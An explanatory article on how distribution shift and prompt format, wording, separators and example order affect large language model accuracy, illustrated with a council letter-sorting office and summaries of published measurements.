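# Distribution shift and prompt sensitivity in large language models, and why they make outputs unreliable at work

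## What does it mean for a language model to be outside its training distribution?

Developers train a large language model on a large body of text to predict the next piece of text, and people then use it to answer questions, write, sort documents or carry out tasks. Its behavior depends heavily on its training text, but the text people later give it always differs somewhat from that text. The new text may have a different layout or come from people who write differently, and some of the facts behind it may have changed. Statisticians call any such difference distribution shift. A related problem is prompt sensitivity, in which a model's answers change when someone alters the input without changing its meaning.

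Both problems matter to organisations that act on a model's answers. Suppose a town council office uses a model to sort letters from the public and draft replies. Each letter has to reach the right department, and each reply has to be correct under the rules in force that week. Staff tried the model on last year's letters and liked the results. How well those results predict its performance on next year's letters depends on how the two sets differ.

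### How a model gets from collected text to an answer

Developers first split text into tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. A token averages roughly four characters of English. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the 5.93 trillion tokens of one large training run at 23.7 terabytes, or about four bytes each. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability, and repeats this across all the training text.

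A model at this stage continues text, which is different from answering a letter. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes how the training target changes from the next token in the text, to an answer somebody selected, to a ranking of answers.

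Most companies don't publish the details of their training, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete run at the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedia text. The next stages used a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, then long documents, then instructions, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on scored tasks. The instruction and feedback stages together used about 45 billion tokens, under one percent of the pretraining total.

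The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the texts and tasks in all of this training data, and developers largely choose the frequencies. The Olmo team trained many small models on different mixtures, used their scores to predict which mixture would do best, and ended up with a much higher proportion of science and software text than the web contains. They also repeated pages that a quality filter rated highly. In one example they give, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% are left out. The sources also end at different dates, with the Wikipedia text stopping in March 2023 and one of the mathematics collections in September 2024.

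When a language model is in use, its only information beyond its training comes from the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it answers. At the council office, the prompt contains an instruction, a list of departments, perhaps a few letters already sorted correctly, and the new letter. All of this forms one sequence of tokens, so a new layout for the list changes the input just as a differently worded letter does.

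### The standard forms of distribution shift

Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it, and p(x, y) for how often the pair occurs. Distribution shift then means

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y)

which is the definition that the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives, with "test" in place of "use". On its own it is too broad to help anyone. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, notes that it covers even the case where every right answer becomes wrong and every wrong one right. The useful versions say which part of p(x, y) changes and which part stays put.

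**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the right answer to each input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, an office opens a web form, and people who used to send typed paragraphs now send two unpunctuated lines from a phone. But a complaint about a missed bin collection still belongs with the waste department.

**Label shift** is a change in how often each right answer occurs, p(y), while the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x | y), stays the same. If the council raises its charges, for example, appeals might go from one letter in twenty to one in three, though they still read much as before. This causes the most trouble with ambiguous letters. "I am writing about the amount on my bill" was probably a payment query when appeals were rare, but now it may well be an appeal.

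**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), so the same input has a different right answer. For example, if the council hands garden waste to a contractor, a letter about it that belonged with one department on Friday belongs with another on Monday. The change need not involve time. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news into "local" and "world", where the right label for an identical article depends on where the newspaper is. Michel also includes disagreement between annotators, such as two professional translators who follow slightly different conventions.

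These definitions come from a setting where developers train a program on labelled examples of the one task it will do. They fit a general-purpose model only loosely, since nobody trained it on this council's letters labelled with this council's departments. Real changes also tend to combine several kinds of shift. The web form changes how people write, but probably also who writes and what they write about. Zhao warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is, and that seems right here.

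### Why a low error rate does not carry over

Suppose the model misfiles 2% of the letters to the office that raise one matter and 30% of those that raise several. Last year, 5% of the letters raised several matters. This year, after the council merges some of its services, 40% do.

| | Error rate | Share last year | Share this year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One matter | 2% | 95% | 60% |
| Several matters | 30% | 5% | 40% |
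| All letters | | 3.4% wrong | 13.2% wrong |

The average error rate rises from 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4% to 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 30% = 13.2%. Out of a thousand letters, 132 now go to the wrong desk, up from 34, even though the model and its error rate on each type are the same. Michel calls this sub-population shift, meaning that the same kinds of input appear in different proportions. He points out that it often goes unnoticed because the people who put together a collection of text may not know that it mixes several kinds, such as British and American English.

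Knowing the two separate error rates would help the office, but it usually has only the 3.4% average. That average is consistent with getting all the hard letters right, and also with getting 68% of them wrong (0.05 × 68% = 3.4%) and none of the others. After the change in the mix, the overall error rate would be about 2% in the first case and 27% in the second.

All of this assumes that the hard letters appeared in the trial. Zhao argues that if a type of input never occurs in training, the training data alone cannot guarantee correct answers on it. Two worlds could agree on every input that occurred in training but require opposite answers on the new type. The training data are identical in both, so the learning procedure produces the same model, which must be wrong about the new type in at least one of them. Determining which answer is right requires a further assumption about how old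 and new cases relate.

What theory can offer is a bound with conditions attached. For tasks with two possible answers, Zhao presents a result by Ben-David and colleagues:

error in use ≤ error in training + ½ d + λ

Here d measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are, based on how much the rate of disagreement between two available classifiers can differ from one set to the other. λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier could reach across both settings. Covariate shift can make d large, and concept shift can make λ large because no fixed rule can send garden-waste letters to both the old department and the new one. Training directly reduces only the first term. If a model's training set is unpublished, nobody outside the company can compute the other two.

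### For language models, "outside" is a matter of degree

Developers tend to disclose little about the text they train their models on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness. The mean score was 41, down 17 points in a year, and training data was among the persistently weak areas. Developers that let anyone download their models can also score low, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did.

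Disclosing the training data would make it easier to judge whether a letter lies inside the distribution, but the question would still have no good yes-or-no answer. A collection of trillions of tokens contains at least a little of nearly everything, including misspelt complaints to councils, yet almost any letter of more than a few sentences is a new sequence of words. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem with a toy case. It proposes training a model from scratch, one character at a time, on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors. There is little doubt that a story with typos would be outside that model's distribution, but no one can say the same of a badly typed letter given to a commercial model.

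Broad training data helps somewhat. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2025 survey, reports that models show some resilience to mild changes in the input, but that performance can fall abruptly under severe ones such as highly specialised jargon. Zhao cautions that a model can look robust on a test simply because the test resembles its pretraining data.

Researchers who want a number usually turn to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens u₁ … u_N it is

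perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(uᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Replacing one token in a four-token phrase with one the model gave a probability of 1% raises the perplexity to 5.3.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity as a proxy for distance from the training data, since a decent model of its training text should give low probability to what that text seldom contained. The researchers could check this for the earlier OLMo models, whose training data are public, and found that perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's short word sequences occurred in the data. This is fairly good support for using perplexity to compare groups of texts.

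Perplexity is much less reliable for judging a single text. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar text for a small model of 160 million parameters, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Perplexity scored 99% on Twitter posts and 48% on a collection of reports. Haller and colleagues found that translating statements into French or Spanish barely changed perplexity, but worsened the model's internal separation of true from false statements.

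Part of the trouble is that perplexity averages over tokens. The odd token that raised the perplexity of a four-token phrase from 2 to 5.3 raises that of a 400-token letter from 2 to only about 2.02, even if the token is a "not" that reverses the letter's meaning. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a sharper result for models that have to copy a string of zeros and ones. For a wide class of current designs, if the model copies arbitrarily long stretches of some string with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while the logarithm of its perplexity on the correct copy approaches zero, the best possible value. They tested strings such as a long row of zeros ending in a single one. Copying bits is very different from sorting letters, but the proof shows that low perplexity does not guarantee correctness.

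### Which changes matter to the letter-sorting office

Four changes in the model's input cover most of what an office like this will run into. The prompt may take a different form. The writer may use a dialect, which is a variety of the language shared by a region or social group, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary, or may have a distinctive idiolect, which is one person's language habits. The language may change after training, which linguists call diachronic change. The facts may also change.

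| What changes | Example at the office | Closest standard form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the prompt | A clerk turns the list of departments into a numbered list | Covariate shift |
| Dialect or idiolect | More letters come from people whose grammar is rare in the training text | Covariate shift, often through a new mix of writers |
| The language | A new nickname for a benefit; an old word with a new sense | Covariate shift for new words, concept shift for new meanings |
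| The facts | The deadline for appeals moves from 28 days to 14 | Concept shift |

Some rows fit more than one type of shift. Dialect can also involve concept shift, because the same word may be an insult from one speaker and a friendly term from another. Michel discusses reclaimed slurs, which even human annotators struggle to label without knowing who is speaking. In the last row, the type of shift depends on what the prompt contains. If the clerk pastes the current rules above the letter, the new deadline is part of x. The right answer to that whole prompt never changed, so the shift is in the inputs. Label shift has no row of its own, but it can accompany any of the others because the mix of letters keeps changing.

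### Three senses of "unreliable"

Staff who complain that the model is unreliable may mean that its average accuracy has dropped, as in the example where errors rose from 3.4% to 13.2%. Counting errors over enough letters will reveal such a drop.

They may instead mean that the same case gets different answers. Suppose the office tries two layouts of its prompt on 1,000 letters, and the model sorts 900 correctly with each. The spread, the difference between the best and worst accuracy over equivalent prompts, is zero. But if the 100 errors fall on different letters each time, the layout determines whether 200 residents' letters are sorted correctly. Each of those letters is a flip, a case that goes from right to wrong, or the reverse, when only the form of the prompt changes.

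In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate this general kind of consistency from accuracy for agents, which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks with tools. They run each task repeatedly under identical conditions, take the success rate p for each task, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A system that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has the same average accuracy but scores 0.36. Their separate measure for rephrased prompts, however, divides accuracy on the rephrasings by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. The office's two layouts would get a perfect score on that measure even though answers flip between them.

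The remaining complaint is that nobody can tell beforehand which letters the model will get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues call being able to tell "predictability". They test whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether that confidence is higher for successes than for failures. Predictability can matter more than the error rate. If a model fails on 5% of letters and nearly all of those raise several matters at once, a clerk can handle letters of that kind by hand. If the same 5% has no visible pattern and the model's stated confidence doesn't help identify the failures, the clerk has to read everything.

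## How much do answers change when only the layout or wording of a prompt changes?

Suppose the council office gives a model one letter that a clerk has already sorted, followed by a new one. The prompt could look like this:

```
Letter: My bin was not emptied on Tuesday.
Department: Waste
Letter: I think my council tax band is wrong.
Department:
```

It could also look like this:

```
LETTER - My bin was not emptied on Tuesday. || DEPARTMENT - Waste
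LETTER - I think my council tax band is wrong. || DEPARTMENT -
```

A clerk would give the same answer to both. Only the prompt format differs, meaning the separators, spacing, capitals and other layout. To find out how much the format matters to a model, researchers put the same test questions through many formats and compare the accuracies. If m(p) is the accuracy under format p, the spread is

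max m(p) − min m(p)

and the standard deviation over n formats, with m̄ as their average accuracy, is

σ = √( (1/n) × Σ (m(pᵢ) − m̄)² )

The spread and the standard deviation can give quite different impressions. If four formats score 90% and a fifth scores 60%, the spread is 30 points but the standard deviation is only 12. The spread depends only on the best and worst formats, so it can grow but never shrink as someone tries more of them. A spread of 30 points might mean that accuracy varies with every format, or that one format scores much lower than the rest.

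### Early measurements, 2023 and 2024

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a program that generates equivalent prompt formats and searches for those that perform best and worst. It changes separators, spaces, capitals and the numbering of options, but not the words. The researchers ran it on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They used the same solved examples in the same order each time, because order also affects the answers.

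With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The famous 76-point gap, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, was the largest, about ten times the median. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats and a maximum of 56.

Some of the largest changes in accuracy came from tiny edits. One task asked which of four types of stereotype a passage contained. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must have been systematically favouring wrong labels when the prompt had colons.

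Sclar and colleagues also found no obvious way to improve a format step by step. They made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three scores were in random order.

Rewording an instruction can also change a model's accuracy. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write an average of over 200 versions of each task's instruction, then removed the incorrect ones by hand. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test cases. In one task, the model had to write a word that "omits" a given letter. Changing "omits" to "lacks" lowered UltraLM-13B's accuracy from 62% to 19% and raised Flan-T5-XL's from 54% to 81%.

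The exact percentages here are less reliable than they look because the test appears to be small. The accuracies that Mizrahi and colleagues give for this task are all multiples of 1/26, presumably because there is one test item per letter of the alphabet. If so, UltraLM went from 16 correct answers to 5, which is still a big drop for a one-word change.

More importantly, rewording a prompt can change how models rank against each other. Mizrahi and colleagues measured how similar the model rankings were across wordings using Kendall's W, which equals 1 if every wording produces the same ranking and approaches 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks. It was higher on a set of harder reasoning tasks, from 0.63 to 0.87, but even there one model came first under one wording and ninth under another. A model's score with its best wording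 could also be far above its average. On a rhyming task, two models reached 74% with their best wording but averaged 17% and 15% across all wordings.

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, tested the larger layout choices that software developers make. They gave four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same content as plain text, Markdown (a light markup for headings and lists), and JSON and YAML (two notations for structured data). On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. One version of GPT-4 did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2% compared with 73.9% for JSON. On a programming test, another version of GPT-4 scored 76% with plain text and 22% with JSON.

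He and colleagues also counted how often a model's answer was identical under two formats. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, Markdown and JSON produced identical answers only 16% of the time, whereas GPT-4 stayed above 50% for every pair of formats. The 16% figure probably counts differences in phrasing as different answers, and so understates how often GPT-3.5 chose the same option. GPT-3.5 was right 59.7% of the time with one format and 50% with the other, so even if those results were independent, it would choose the correct option under both on about 30% of the questions.

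### One character between examples

In few-shot prompting, something has to separate the solved examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign, and kept everything else the same. Their MMLU results were:

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread | Standard deviation |
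| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2%) | 16.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 | 8.8 |

GPT-4o has the largest spread, and Su and colleagues take this as evidence that commercial models have the problem too. They do, but the problem looks milder when measured by standard deviation. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the separators, and its score with the question mark was about four standard deviations lower. That one character accounts for more than half of the variance. The standard deviation of the other 29 scores would be a little under 6 points, much like the smaller models'. Six points is still more than enough to change which of two similar models looks better, and Su and colleagues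 could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the separator.

The effect also depends heavily on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spreads for the four open models ranged from 1.8 to 10.5 points.

Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt stating which character separated the examples. This raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 52.2% to 77.8% on a test of common-sense questions, but by only 1.5 points on ARC-Challenge. The large gain on the common-sense test suggests that the model had often failed to work out where one example ended and the next began.

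### Brittlebench: newer models and messier prompts

Most of those models are now several generations old. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Their main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, in which the model has to output the letter of an answer. They altered the prompts in four ways:

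- Word-level noise, such as typos, stray spaces, missing small words like "of", and words split in two or run together.
- Padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text, such as a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrase, in which GPT-4o rewrites the question with different vocabulary, with different syntax, or however it likes.

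Because a typo can destroy the meaning of a question, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest kinds of noise. It judged whether each still contained the information needed to reach the original answer, and found five that did not, such as one where the noise had broken up the phrase "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

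This check shows that the questions were still answerable, but not that they were still easy to read. By default, the typo program selects each word with a 50% chance, then alters each character in a selected word with a 50% chance, which produces more errors than most people make when they write to a council.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the clean prompts, followed by the percentage points it lost to the most harmful change in each group. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contained no solved examples.

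| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level noise | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
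| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst cases in each group, so they overstate the effect of a typical messy prompt. Claude's 6.5-point loss came from random runs of up to ten spaces scattered through the text, including inside words, which looks more like a badly extracted PDF than anything a person would type. Typos lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points, and its average loss across all six kinds of word-level noise was 3.2 points, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5.

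The table doesn't show GPT-5 at its best. Romanou and colleagues ran it with its internal reasoning at the lowest setting, and its clean accuracy was below that of a 32-billion-parameter open model. Six benchmarks is also a small sample. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% interval for the loss from paraphrase was 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5 and 0 to 1.5 points for Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the table no longer covers the current generation.

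Paraphrasing the questions did little to lower any model's scores except GPT-5's, and every paraphrase slightly improved the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models. These results are compatible with the large effects of wording that Mizrahi and colleagues found, because they reworded the instruction, while Romanou and colleagues reworded the question itself and tested newer models. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be in a standard style that is easy for models to process. If so, paraphrases written by people could lower scores more.

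Adding quotation marks around the prompt caused the 21.6-point loss in the bottom row, cutting Llama 3.1 8B's score to 21.9%, about the level of guessing. When the prompt included a few solved examples, the same change cut the score from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below guessing. A model that had only lost track of the question would score higher than that, so Llama must often have failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. Some researchers think such scoring problems explain much of the reported sensitivity.

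A single prompt change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places. Romanou and colleagues also report rank correlations, which equal 1 when the order is unchanged and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models swap. Misspelling half the words gave an average correlation of 0.82, equivalent to a few such swaps. Adding quotation marks or line breaks reordered the models more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

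Real prompts often have several things wrong with them at once. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to prompts for Qwen3 8B, its MMLU scores fell by up to about 45 points, far more than any single change caused. The second change rarely undid the damage from the first, and the order of the two mattered. They tested one small model on one benchmark, so the result shows that the effects can compound but not how much they would in a stronger model.

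Reasoning step by step before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly less sensitive to noise in a test by Romanou and colleagues, which used three of the more harmful kinds of word-level noise. Accuracy fell 2.79 points without the reasoning, from 92.0% to 89.2%, and 2.38 points with it, from 93.0% to 90.6%. These figures leave out questions where the scoring program found no answer, which is one reason they start higher than the 78.6% in the table. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated Claude's reasoning slightly lower when the prompts were noisy, so the noise seems to affect the reasoning as well as the final choice.

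### When the model has to write more than a letter

Language models are rarely used to answer multiple-choice questions, but Romanou and colleagues also tested two benchmarks with longer answers, though only on two open-weight models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level noise reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the noise into its code, so split words in the prompt led to split variable names, and the program wouldn't run even when its logic was right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding reduced the same model's score from 65% to 20%, whereas Llama 3.3 70B lost less than 5 points and gained 12 from added text.

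Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied open-ended answers on a much larger scale. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code or stories, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variations of each. Alibaba's Qwen-plus then answered all 132,000 prompts, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored each answer from 1 to 100. For each instruction they calculated the mean and the standard deviation of its eleven scores. Across instructions, the two were closely related:

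mean score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

with the standard deviation accounting for 70% of the variation in the mean. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that prompts that work well are also robust.

This relationship calls for caution because some of it is arithmetic. One poor answer among eleven both lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 30, the mean falls from 90 to 84.5 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 17. The scoring method also adds variation. Grok scored the eleven answers together and was told to use the whole scale and to give different scores for even subtle differences, so eleven nearly identical answers would not have received identical scores.

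The variations weren't all equivalent either. Two of the five rewriting methods added irrelevant background or made the request vaguer, with words such as "roughly" and "if applicable". Grok judged every answer against the original instruction, so a sensible answer to a vaguer request could lose marks. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when people ask for things unclearly than of what happens when only the wording changes.

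Xie and colleagues built a program that rewrites a prompt with more specialised terms and more explicit instructions. Across six types of task, this reduced the standard deviation of Grok's scores by 23% to 53%. The mean score rose for four of them, including code and logic puzzles, but fell from 78.9 to 72.6 for creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 for health questions. Replacing "sort a list" with a request for a particular sorting algorithm will naturally make the answers more alike, since it rules out most of the possible answers.

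### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

Everything so far concerns averages, except He and colleagues' count of identical answers. An average can hide flips like those between the office's two layouts, and Romanou and colleagues also have a way to measure these.

Write Yᵢⱼ = 1 if the model answers item i correctly under prompt j, and Yᵢⱼ = 0 if it doesn't. Let aᵢ be the share of prompts under which it gets item i right, and let a be its accuracy over everything. Since Y is always 0 or 1, its total variance is a(1 − a), and this splits into two parts:

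a(1 − a) = mean of (aᵢ − a)² + mean of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that this is true. The first part equals (mean of aᵢ²) − a², and the second equals a − (mean of aᵢ²). The aᵢ² terms cancel and leave a − a².

The first part, the item component, is large when the model consistently gets some items right and others wrong. The second part is the prompt component. An item adds nothing to it if the model's answer is always right or always wrong, and adds the most if the answer is right with half of the prompts and wrong with the other half. Romanou and colleagues divide the prompt component by the total and call the result the brittleness score.

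Here is a small example with four items and four prompts:

| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | aᵢ | (aᵢ − a)² | aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | right | right | right | right | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
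| Accuracy or mean | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Every prompt scores 50%, so the spread and the standard deviation over prompts are both zero. But items C and D, half of the items, flip between prompts, so the brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.25 = 50%.

If item D behaved exactly like item C, the four prompts would score 75%, 75%, 25% and 25%, a spread of 50 points. Both variance components would stay at 0.125 and the brittleness score would still be 50%. So the score measures how much answers depend on the prompt, but it can be the same whether choosing prompt 1 would solve the problem or no choice of prompt would help.

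If someone draws two prompts at random for an item, the chance that one leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one is 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ). Averaged over items, this chance is twice the prompt component, or 25% in the example.

Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt component made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. For a model with 80% accuracy, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A quarter of that is 0.04, which means two random prompts would disagree on about 8% of the items. An organisation that checked only average accuracy could easily see a change of 2 or 3 points and miss most of these disagreements.

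Romanou and colleagues acknowledge limits to these scores. A harsher set of changes would raise every model's score, so the scores are useful only for comparing models tested under the same changes. The scores also ignore cases where one wrong answer turns into a different wrong answer. The most serious limit is that they ran each prompt only once. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, whatever the prompt, and was run once on each of many prompts, the formula would attribute almost all of its variance to the prompts. Romanou and colleagues reduced this problem for Claude by turning off random sampling, but they still describe the prompt component as an upper bound.

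In a technical report from Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, researchers asked GPT-4o every question 100 times under each condition to rule out chance. Starting with "Please" instead of "I order" changed the accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points. With that many repetitions, luck is not a plausible explanation for the largest shifts. Accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, and the differences roughly cancelled out over the whole set. This is the pattern of items C and D in the table, observed in a real model.

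*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam (Sadrieh, 2026), indicates that this pattern is common. Sadrieh studied four models from two families and measured how much of the variability on each example came from the interaction between the wording and that example, rather than from some wordings being better in general. The interaction accounted for 54% on average, and for over 70% on two benchmarks, one about whether a statement follows from a text and the other about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. If the same is true of the council's letters, the office could test ten layouts, keep the most accurate one, and still misfile letters that a rejected layout would have sorted correctly.

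## Does the order of examples and options matter?

A few-shot prompt at the council office might contain four solved examples, two for each department, before the new letter:

```
Letter: My bin was not emptied on Tuesday.
Department: Waste
Letter: I think my council tax band is wrong.
Department: Tax
Letter: The recycling lorry broke my gate.
Department: Waste
Letter: Can I pay my council tax monthly?
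Department: Tax
Letter: (the new letter)
Department:
```

Su and colleagues changed only the character between examples, but reordering the examples can also change a model's answers, even though a clerk would learn the same thing from any order. The four examples have 24 possible orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and ten examples have more than 3.6 million.

### The 24 orders in 2021

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) showed language models four labelled film reviews, two positive and two negative, and had the models label other reviews. They tried all 24 orders of the four examples on versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy, comparable to a program trained specifically for the task, while others gave around 50%, the same as guessing.

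Larger models were more consistent on some tasks but not on others. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs. It averaged 71.2% at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

Good orders also didn't carry over from one model to another. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version. Lu and colleagues ranked the orders by accuracy on two sizes of GPT-3 and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.05). An office that found a good order by trial and error would have had to start again with every new model.

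Most of the bad orders failed in the same way, with the model giving nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose an order without any further labelled data:

1. Give the model each of the 24 orders and let it continue the text with an invented review. Pool these reviews and throw away the labels the model gave them.
2. Under each order, have the model label the whole pool, and record the share p of reviews that get each label.
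3. Compute the entropy, −Σ p log p, for each order and keep the orders with the highest values.

If an order leads the model to label half the pool positive, its entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and if the model labels 90% positive, the entropy is 0.33. Keeping the four orders with the highest entropy improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average across eleven classification tasks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, accuracy on film reviews rose from 66.8% to 81.8%. The four orders that did best on real labelled reviews averaged 86.1%.

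The method only detects lopsided answers. An order that made the model label reviews at random would also have high entropy. And if 70% of the council's letters really are about waste, an even split is the wrong target.

### Three biases and a correction

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, looked into why GPT-3's answers were so unstable. In one case, swapping the only two examples in a film-review prompt cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. They identified three biases:

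- **Majority label bias** favours answers that occur often in the examples. On a test of factual questions with four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, though only 24.7% should have.
- **Recency bias** favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so here recency outweighed the majority.
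- **Common token bias** favours words that are frequent in the pretraining text. Given 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

Of the three biases, only recency bias directly explains why order matters. Majority label bias depends on which examples someone picks, and common token bias depends on the names of the labels. For example, a model sorting letters by department might send more to "Waste" than to "Environmental Services" because of the name.

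Zhao and colleagues correct for all three at once with a method they call contextual calibration. They keep the prompt but replace the new case with an input with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%. In their example, GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive" and 38.2% to "Negative".

The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. Suppose a real review gets 58% positive and 42% negative:

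Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

The correction changes the answer from positive to negative. With two labels, it is the same as raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities from three empty inputs. A later variant, batch calibration, estimates the bias from a batch of real inputs instead.

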